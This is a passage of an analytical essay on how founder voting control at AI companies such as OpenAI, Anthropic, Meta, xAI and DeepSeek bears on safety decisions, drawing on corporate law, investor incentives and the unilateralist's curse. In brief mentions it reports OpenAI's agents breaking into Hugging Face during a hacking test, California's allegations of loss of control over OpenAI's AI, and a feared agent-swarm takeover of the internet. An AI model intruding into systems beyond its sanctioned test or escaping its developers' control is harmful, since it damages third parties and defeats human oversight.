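| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 82.3% | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk himself | No set date; Class B elects most directors while any Class B share exists | Holders of at least 3% of the stock |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, alongside the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 50.1% through Founder LLC, about 61% with the founders' own stock | Four of the seven directors; the trust firmly controls three | Starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days | Shareholders, who need $2 million of stock for suits over the public purpose |

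### Votes, office and loyalty

Musk and Zuckerberg each have voting control of their companies and serve as chief executive. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have voting control but Pichai is chief executive, so the founders could remove him if he took too many risks. This check works only if they are paying attention and are more cautious than he is.

Anthropic's founders also have both executive authority and voting power, although they share control of the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Altman runs OpenAI without that voting power. Despite these differences, the chief executive or a delegate appears to make most release decisions at all five companies.

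OpenAI is the only one of these companies where staff loyalty has reversed a decision about who runs the company, which happened in 2023. The petition at Google and the departures of xAI's co-founders had no such effect. Google has many thousands of other engineers and a very profitable older business, whereas OpenAI in 2023 had little of value apart from its few hundred employees.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Each share has one vote, and the largest holders are investment firms such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the stock. Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, owns a tiny fraction of the company. If enough shareholders lost confidence in him, they could elect directors who would replace him. Microsoft trains its own AI models, the MAI models, but for years it relied mainly on OpenAI's, so it provides less evidence about decisions about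 frontier models.

### Three private laboratories

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, belongs largely to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. He held about 84% of DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Chinese company records, but may have sold some stock since. With a stake that size, other investors would be unable to overrule him, though the Chinese state still could.

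Chinese rules require many public AI services to undergo a security assessment before launch, and the state can also put informal pressure on a company. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips delayed the model. Jack Ma's experience shows how little power voting control can give a founder in China. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, days after he criticised them. He gave up control of Ant in 2023.

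The Chinese government could stop Liang from releasing a dangerous model, but it could also push him to move faster, and its regulation has focused heavily on political content. DeepSeek has published no safety framework.

Safe Superintelligence depends heavily on Ilya Sutskever, who founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy after leaving OpenAI. The founders said they would build only a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They have not published their voting terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether investors could force the founders to change the plan.

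Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025, when Gross left for Meta. Meta had tried to buy the company, but Sutskever refused. That November he said he might release AI gradually rather than wait until superintelligence was ready, partly so that people could see what AI could do. As far as is known, nobody forced him to reconsider. As at Anthropic, a leader with some protection from investors could still change his mind about a central safety plan.

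Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The Information reported that year that her vote on the board counts for one more than all the other directors' votes combined, which means she always has a majority.

This arrangement is stronger than ordinary super-voting stock in one way, because Murati could outvote directors at the meeting where they opposed her, while Zuckerberg has to replace his. Members of the founding team also reportedly held shares with 100 times the normal votes and had assigned those votes to her.

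Murati's voting control could not stop three co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A young laboratory has little to sell apart from its researchers' work, so her control matters much less if they leave.

### One proposal and its answers

In September 2026 the heads of these companies had to respond publicly to the same safety proposal. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for slower progress in AI's capabilities (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar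 swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and he thought an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
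- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators. Altman wrote the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would do the same. On 13 September he added that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes both posts, as well as Nadella's support for independent auditors and for turning the proposal into "more than just talk". Nadella also announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models.

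Musk replied, "Dario is right." He also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not commit xAI to any policy. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

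Demis Hassabis posted that the direction was right but the details needed work. He repeated his proposal for an industry body that would set standards and test models. He had stopped running Google DeepMind the month before, so he had less authority than Pichai to commit Google.

Zuckerberg disagreed about coordination. In his post about the Muse delay, he wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he saw legal liability as one of those incentives. He did support using outside evaluators. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he called this "industry best practice" and said Meta's AI laboratory already did it in several areas.

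Some critics thought the companies were asking for too much. David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, said the companies could slow down without the government if they wanted to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of trying to form a cartel and write the rules for everyone else. Both objections are mainly about coordination, and neither is a reason for a company to refuse outside evaluators.

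### Which promises bound anyone?

None of these posts created a clear legal duty, and nobody agreed to a particular limit on the pace of progress. The promise to embed evaluators was the only one specific enough for outsiders to check, and Anthropic and OpenAI carried it out differently.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly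 question the removals.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups to carry out embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits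 on its work.

Those limits are tighter than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management might therefore keep quiet. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these restrictions and OpenAI's response that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

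Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger thezvi, who also analysed Anthropic's prospectus, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but not necessarily to give them employee-like access.

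California sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over the company's AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Voting power does not explain these responses well. Musk and Zuckerberg could most easily have committed their companies, but they promised nothing new. Altman has no voting control and promised more than OpenAI delivered, yet neither of OpenAI's boards is known to have obstructed him. Anthropic kept its promise most fully, but Amodei made it before the founders had their voting majority. He also had the advantage of choosing a promise his company was ready to keep.

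### Do companies with concentrated control get worse safety grades?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices, the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, covering 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the Institute averaged their grades.

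In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A) (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Meta came fourth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports failing scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the relevant voting shares are those from about that date. Fortune (2025) gives the ranking from the previous edition, which covered eight companies.

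| Company | Founder control around June 2026 | Place in December 2025 | Place in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No guaranteed founder majority | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | No founder majority | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, 52.7% of Alphabet's votes | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | 6 | 4 |
| xAI | Musk, about 85% of SpaceX's votes | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Liang, about 84% of the stock in early 2025 | 7 | 8 |

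The July order of the five American companies runs exactly from least to most concentrated founder control. A random order would have only a 2 in 120 chance of placing the two companies without a founder majority first and the other three after them in ascending order of voting control. There are good reasons not to rely on this pattern as evidence against founder control.

The pattern depends on the date. In December, xAI ranked above Meta. Musk and Zuckerberg controlled their companies throughout the time between the two editions, but Meta rose two places and xAI fell three, so something other than control must have changed. Anthropic's founders have since acquired about 61% of the votes, roughly the same share as Zuckerberg has at Meta. If Anthropic keeps its grade, the next edition will have one tightly controlled company at the top and another near the bottom.

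Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of voting control from other differences between them. Google was working on AI long before xAI existed. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may value caution more than people who post Grok's replies on a social network. Founders' attitudes could explain both a company's voting structure and its grade. Anthropic's founders created a trust to limit their investors' power because they were already worried about AI, and with those worries their company would probably have scored well under ordinary voting rules too.

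The grades also reward disclosure. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The first three were the only companies to fail. A developer could do careful work in private and still get a poor grade, although outsiders would have little reason to trust work they could not see. Reviewers may also give a company credit in its governance grade for limits on its founders' power, in which case part of the link between control and grades would come from how the Institute calculates the grades.

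Good grades don't guarantee safe conduct either. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, but its agents attacked Hugging Face within weeks of the Institute's cut-off date. The index also omits Microsoft, the most useful comparison for a study of founder control.

The reviewers' comments on individual companies are more informative than the ranking. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, although a different person or group controlled each company.

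## Does protection from investors lead to safer decisions?

Since safety grades cannot settle what founder control does to safety, the case for control depends on an argument about incentives and on research into older industries. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety costs a company money now, in delayed sales, extra staff and computing power it could use for something else.
2. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, who do not pay for it.
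3. Investors can replace leaders who spend too much on it.
4. Leaders whom investors cannot replace are therefore freer to spend.

These premises show only that a protected leader can choose more safety. For founder control to make decisions safer, the founder must also want to spend more on safety than investors would allow. The argument applies only to safety work that does not pay for itself, since investors have no reason to oppose work that wins customers or prevents lawsuits.

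### Google's letter and the founder's vision

Larry Page and Sergey Brin made an early version of the argument in 2004. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, they told investors that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts, and that shares with ten votes each would make it harder for outsiders to influence Google. They also wrote that Google had "a responsibility to the world" because people needed free and unbiased information, and that the share structure would help Google meet it.

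Page and Brin were willing to give up some short-term gains for the public's benefit because they believed that shareholders would also be better off in the end. They admitted that they might be wrong, and that some studies had found that dual-class shares lowered a company's share price.

In the same letter, Page and Brin promised to take more risks. They would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and accept stranger projects as the possible rewards grew. Their votes would protect these risky projects from investors just as they would protect any sacrifice for the public.

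Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, were due to have 37.6% of the votes after the listing. The founders predicted that their control would grow as other people's shares changed hands, and by 2026 the two alone had a majority of the votes. They repeated the argument about short-term pressure in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* to defend a plan for non-voting shares.

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani turned this kind of argument into a theory. A new business takes years to build, and investors who see poor results cannot easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky. Even with the same information, they may disagree with the founder about the future. If the founder has control, investors cannot close the business or replace the founder before the plan has had time to work.

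Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling immediately, but he insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually closed the company. Investors in his second company replaced him after a similar quarrel, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Ford kept control of his third company, the Ford Motor Company, which became enormously successful.

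Ford's quarrels resemble a dispute over whether an AI model is ready for release. But Goshen and Hamdani define a founder's vision as a plan that the founder genuinely believes will earn more than the market rate of return, with all shareholders sharing that return in proportion to their stock. A founder who delays a model to win customers' trust fits this definition. A delay to protect strangers falls outside it if the founder never expects to recover the money, so the theory gives shareholders no reason to accept such a delay.

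### What courts let a controller do for outsiders

Ford later tested this limit himself. He owned 58% of his company's stock, and had said that shareholders had made enough money and that he wanted to benefit workers and customers. In 1919, in Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, Michigan's highest court ordered the company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. But it let him expand his factories, because it regarded that as a business decision.

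A Delaware court took a similar position in eBay v. Newmark in 2010. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran craigslist, a website for classified advertisements that made little effort to maximise its income. Newmark owned 42.6% of the company and Buckmaster 29%. The online marketplace eBay owned the remaining 28.4% and had started a competing site. The opinion from Delaware Courts describes three steps that the two men took against eBay in January 2008:

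- They staggered the elections of the three directors, so eBay could no longer put all its votes behind one candidate and win a seat.
- They offered each shareholder one new share for every five on which the shareholder gave craigslist the first chance to buy. Both men accepted and eBay did not, so its stake fell to 24.9%. It had needed 25% to elect a director under the old rules.
- They adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets other shareholders buy new stock for almost nothing if someone acquires too many shares. It would have made buying more stock ruinously expensive for eBay.

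Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. Chancellor William Chandler rejected this defence, writing that serving people other than shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". Directors cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", he concluded, as quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010). Chandler cancelled the pill and the new shares but let the staggered board stand, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

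Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and the two men kept control of it. He also said the court would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture would eventually benefit shareholders. In practice, the ruling limits what founders can say about a costly safety decision more than the decision itself. A founder at an ordinary Delaware company could delay a model on the ground that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, but would be in more trouble after announcing that shareholders would never benefit, especially if the founder was also weakening another shareholder's rights.

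Delaware courts give controllers room to pursue other aims too. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon discusses an old case in which Sinclair Oil made a Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to expand elsewhere. The court allowed this because minority shareholders received the same dividend per share. Gordon argues that directors may likewise choose to avoid harming outsiders, although Delaware law requires this only where other laws do.

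As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI Group can openly accept lower returns for the sake of safety, without having to claim that shareholders will eventually gain. Newmark and Buckmaster would have benefited from that freedom, but Delaware didn't create the legal form until 2013.

### A careless founder gets the same protection

Suppose that investors would spend $i$ on safety and the founder would spend $f$. If $p$ measures the founder's protection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control, a simple model of actual spending is

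$$i + p(f - i).$$

More protection from investors raises safety spending when the founder would spend more than investors would, and lowers it when the founder would spend less. If investors would spend $100 million and the founder $40 million, giving the founder complete control cuts spending by $60 million. The effect across an industry depends on which founders obtain control. Investors mostly grant it to founders who they think will make them rich, which does not favor cautious founders.

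Investors are not necessarily more cautious than founders either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a fanciful vision that exposes the company to excessive risk. It also notes that hedge funds have strong incentives to push companies into risky strategies because they earn a share of their investors' gains. The record at frontier developers is also mixed. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk to their business, while Zuckerberg overruled executives who wanted to remove an Instagram feature that might harm young users.

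*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that a founder who is the best person to lead a company when it lists may not be the best later, because the technology and the market change and the founder ages. Yet the founder's control can last for life. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money when they make mistakes. They may still refuse to give up control, because its personal benefits are worth more to them than their part of any rise in the share price. Sumner Redstone, for example, controlled about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom into his nineties, while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

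A founder's judgment about AI could become outdated much faster. Experience with the chatbots of 2023 is a poor guide to agents that can break into other companies' computers. A founder who was unusually worried about AI may grow used to the danger, or come to care more about beating a competitor. Anthropic arranged for its founders' joint control to end only when most of them have left, so this arrangement offers little protection if they all change their minds.

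### What an owner of the whole market would want

Many investors own stock in thousands of companies, often through index funds, and would lose money if one company damaged the rest of the economy. This weakens the argument for protection, which assumes that investors care only about the company's profits.

Imagine an AI company worth $1.5 trillion in a stock market worth $60 trillion. A catastrophic event could destroy the company and halve the value of the market. The company can reduce the chance of that event by 0.1 percentage points by delaying a model, at a cost of $10 billion. An owner's expected saving from the delay is that reduction multiplied by what the owner would lose in the event.

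| | Owner of the whole market | Owner of the company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens | $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Expected saving from the delay | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected gain or loss | $20 billion gain | $8.5 billion loss |

The result is the same for anyone who owns a small part of the market or the company, because costs and savings shrink in proportion. An investor who owns a little of everything wants the delay, while a founder with all their money in the company has a financial reason to oppose it. The delay is worthwhile for the market owner if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.03 percentage points, and for the company's owner if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.67 points, or 20 times as much. For any reduction between those figures, giving control to investors would be safer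 than giving it to a founder who cared only about money.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can estimate a model's danger this precisely. If customers bought from another listed company during the delay, the market owner would lose less than $10 billion. But if that competitor released an equally dangerous model, the delay would also prevent less harm.

Founders may care about more than money, and a small stake makes it easier for them to act on that concern. With 10% of this company, a founder would lose an expected $850 million by delaying, while the owners of other companies would be saved an expected $28.5 billion. A founder who values a dollar of other people's losses at three cents would choose the delay. With half the company, the founder would need to value it at about 15 cents. When founders hold a much smaller share of the company than of its votes, those with some concern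 for outsiders therefore lose less money by being cautious, but those with none also lose less by being reckless.

Diversified investors rarely act on this reasoning. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, but an individual shareholder, James McRitchie, sued Meta in October 2022 for harming diversified investors. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reports that he also challenged the company's share repurchases, noting that Meta spent $44 billion on them in 2021 while its board was pointing to $5 billion of safety spending. The AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 would have failed even without the founders' votes against them, though none was about the danger of a catastrophe. In its letter to SpaceX, the Council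 of Institutional Investors argued for equal votes mainly to secure accountability to shareholders and better long-term returns.

Fund managers have little to gain by acting. If a manager's clients own 5% of the whole market in the example, the delay would make them better off by an expected $1 billion. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only another $500,000, perhaps less than the cost of a campaign against a famous chief executive. Competing funds that did nothing would get the same benefit per dollar invested.

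Diversified investors' interests may also conflict with safety. Gordon explains that they often favour risky strategies at individual companies, because one company's failure barely affects a large portfolio. They would have a financial reason to oppose an AI release that could crash the economy, but could welcome one that might bankrupt only its developer. Their financial incentives depend only on stock prices, so harm to people who own no stock changes those incentives only if it also hurts companies.

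In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) describes another problem that the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock identified. Investors who own several competitors can gain if all of them produce less and raise prices, while customers lose. At AI companies, such investors might support a slowdown that did nothing for safety.

J. Travis Laster, the judge who dismissed McRitchie's suit, called harm to outsiders a serious concern and the best part of McRitchie's argument. But he thought Delaware could do little about it, because companies that disliked a strict rule could incorporate in another state. He also wrote sample charter clauses that would make a company's directors serve diversified investors. Founders who wanted to bind themselves could adopt such a clause before listing, when they usually have enough votes to write the charter.

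### Returns under founder control

Most research on dual-class companies measures returns to shareholders rather than harm to other people. Ritter studied companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024. He compared their returns for up to three years after the close of the first trading day with those of older listed companies of similar size and valuation.

| Type of listing | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies, in percentage points |
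|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 |

Investors in dual-class technology companies did much better on average, but founder control may not be the reason. Founders with especially promising companies can demand more votes, so the best companies may be more likely to have dual-class shares. Dual-class technology companies were also less likely to go public around the peak of the dot-com bubble. In 1999 or 2000, 13% of them did, compared with about 20% of single-class ones. Comparing similar companies corrects for only part of these differences.

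Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's claim about decline. A European Corporate Governance Institute paper, as summarised by CNA, followed companies for longer and found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than single-class ones but tend to trade at a discount about seven to nine years after listing. This fits the claim, although the companies' growth could have slowed for reasons unrelated to control. Another study found that dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks, had higher returns than the others over five and ten years. Both results can be true, because a stock with a low valuation can still bring good returns.

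Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both have been public long enough for the discount to appear. It is too early to look for it at SpaceX or Anthropic. These studies help investors value shares in founder-controlled companies, but a company can earn high returns for its shareholders while endangering other people.

### Pollution and workplace injuries

Studies of pollution and injuries address safety more directly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel used American workplace injury records to compare companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 5–15% higher in the first group, where employees had heavier workloads and companies had cut discretionary spending.

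This is good evidence that pressure from financial markets can reduce safety, though a busy year might raise both profits and injuries. AI companies could similarly cut safety staff or shorten tests to meet a target. But the pressure on them comes more from expected growth than from quarterly profits, and founders' votes do not remove it, as Anthropic's commitments show.

Family-controlled companies seem to pollute less, especially where their operations are concentrated in one area. In *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010), Pascual Berrone and colleagues found this pattern in five years of mandatory toxic-emissions reports from 194 listed American companies. Their explanation was that families care about their reputation among their neighbours. That motive would probably be weaker at an AI company, because a dangerous model can hurt people anywhere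 in the world and the company's founder may never meet them.

*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2020) compares private and listed companies using greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed companies and were less likely to receive environmental penalties, even after accounting for industry, location and other differences. Private companies owned by investment firms did no better than listed ones. These findings support the case for protection from financial investors. But among listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, so some investors may reduce harm.

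Activist hedge funds can reduce pollution without intending to. *Environmental Externalities of Activism* (Akey and Appel, 2019) found that emissions fell by about 17% at factories owned by companies these funds had targeted, apparently because the factories produced less rather than because they became cleaner. Activists at an AI company might likewise slow the development of dangerous models by getting the company to spend less. Many of Meta's investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on AI, and his votes let him continue it. But other investors are eager to pay for larger models, so shareholder pressure could also speed up development.

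Diversified investors have sometimes got companies to pollute less. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2021), by S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma, examines a campaign that New York City's pension funds began in 2014. Companies the funds targeted over environmental problems cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions compared with similar companies. The funds could check the results because American factories must report many of their emissions to the government. Shareholders have no comparable figures for the danger of an AI model, so they would find it harder to tell whether a founder was being careful or whether their own campaign had worked.

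## The dangers of leaving the decision to one person or a few

A founder who would spend more on safety than investors want may still be the wrong person to decide how much danger everyone else should face. Critics argue that one person makes mistakes others might have caught, that the people who found AI companies are unusually keen to build AI, that the public never agreed to the risk, and that a leader with capable enough AI could use it to seize power.

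### How often someone makes the wrong call

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. Marcus doubts Altman's honesty. But honest leaders can also misjudge a model, and the chance that at least one of them will grows with the number of companies.

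The unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want the common good, a harmful action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them wrongly judges it to be beneficial. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't.

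In their model, an action has a true value $V$, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person's estimate is $V$ plus a random error, and $F(x)$ is the probability that the error is below $x$. A person wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action with probability $p = 1 - F(-V)$. If $N$ people decide independently, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and each chief executive has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the model safe. The chance that at least one company releases its model is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With ten companies it would be 65%.

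A group inside each company could make such mistakes much rarer. If a release needs a majority of seven independent judges, each with the same 10% error rate, the company errs only when four or more are wrong at once:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{7-k}\approx 0.003.$$

The judges have to be independent, though. The table shows what happens when they are not. The chief executive is one of the seven.

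| Who decides at each company | Chance that one company errs | Chance that at least one of five errs |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive alone | 10% | 41% |
| A majority of seven independent judges | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| The same, but half the time all seven accept one safety report that is wrong 10% of the time | 5.1% | 23% |
| The same as the independent seven, but two judges always follow the chief executive | 3.4% | 16% |
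| The same as the independent seven, but three judges always follow the chief executive | 10% | 41% |

Three colleagues loyal to the chief executive are enough to make the group useless, because the four of them form a majority. Directors who owe their seats to a founder may well vote out of the same kind of loyalty. Shared beliefs and sources of information weaken the group in a similar way. The majority vote among Anthropic's seven founders covers shareholder matters rather than releases, so it is not a safeguard of this kind.

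The unilateralist's curse comes from having several companies that can each act alone, so it is not really an argument against founders. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting one arbitrarily chosen person, such as the tallest, decide for everybody would remove it. If one founder controlled all five companies, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to 10%. It would fall further, to 0.9%, if no company could release such a model until three of the five chief executives agreed. That is lower than the figure for seven independent judges at every company, and nobody would have to give up shares.

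Such an agreement would work less well if the chief executives all made the same mistake, which is likely when their companies use similar training methods and share some outside evaluators. If their judgments always matched, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% with or without the agreement, and all five companies would release their models together.

People who know about the curse can also correct for it without any agreement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues this in response to readers who treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution is needed when an action is as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are typically as large as the action's value. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate of the action's value above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate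 above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, above 1.

A chief executive would therefore have to treat competitors' restraint as evidence of danger, but in a race it looks more like a chance to get ahead. Companies also keep many of their test results private, so an outsider may not know whether a competitor held back a model because it was dangerous or because it wasn't very good.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without society's consent have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably disagreed. But they reply that people may remember the successes better. Most past mavericks' failures also stayed small, so society could survive many of them. That makes the historical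 record a poor guide to actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

### Who starts an AI company

A vote among the heads of AI companies would also favour those who wanted to act all along. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea, and such a vote would leave them out.

This effect can be strong. In the same model, suppose that 1,000 people could each start an AI company, that building advanced AI would in fact be harmful, with a value of −1, and that their estimates of that value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 159 of them would mistakenly think AI beneficial. If only those 159 started companies, their average estimate would be about +0.5, and a majority vote among them would not correct the error because every founder would favour building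 it.

The founders' histories fit this pattern. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Anthropic's founders all worried that AI was dangerous, and each time they responded by starting another company to build it that they would run themselves.

Amodei attributes more to chance. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people came to lead such fast-growing companies. He is probably right that chance affected which founders succeeded, but they had all already decided to build AI.

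Selection continues after a company is founded, because people who lose faith in it tend to leave. Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa conclude from his account, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is not. Some current Anthropic researchers publicly shared part of his concern, so not everyone with doubts had left. OpenAI also appointed Christiano to its nonprofit board knowing that he feared a catastrophe.

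The founders may still be right. If AI's true value were +1 instead of −1, about 841 of the 1,000 people would favour building it, and those who started companies would still be unanimous. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the founders' confidence about whether AI is worth building. A founder who believes in building AI can also still limit a model's release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The selection argument is much stronger when the question is whether to stop building altogether, because founders would have to abandon the belief that led them to start the company.

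### Nobody elected them

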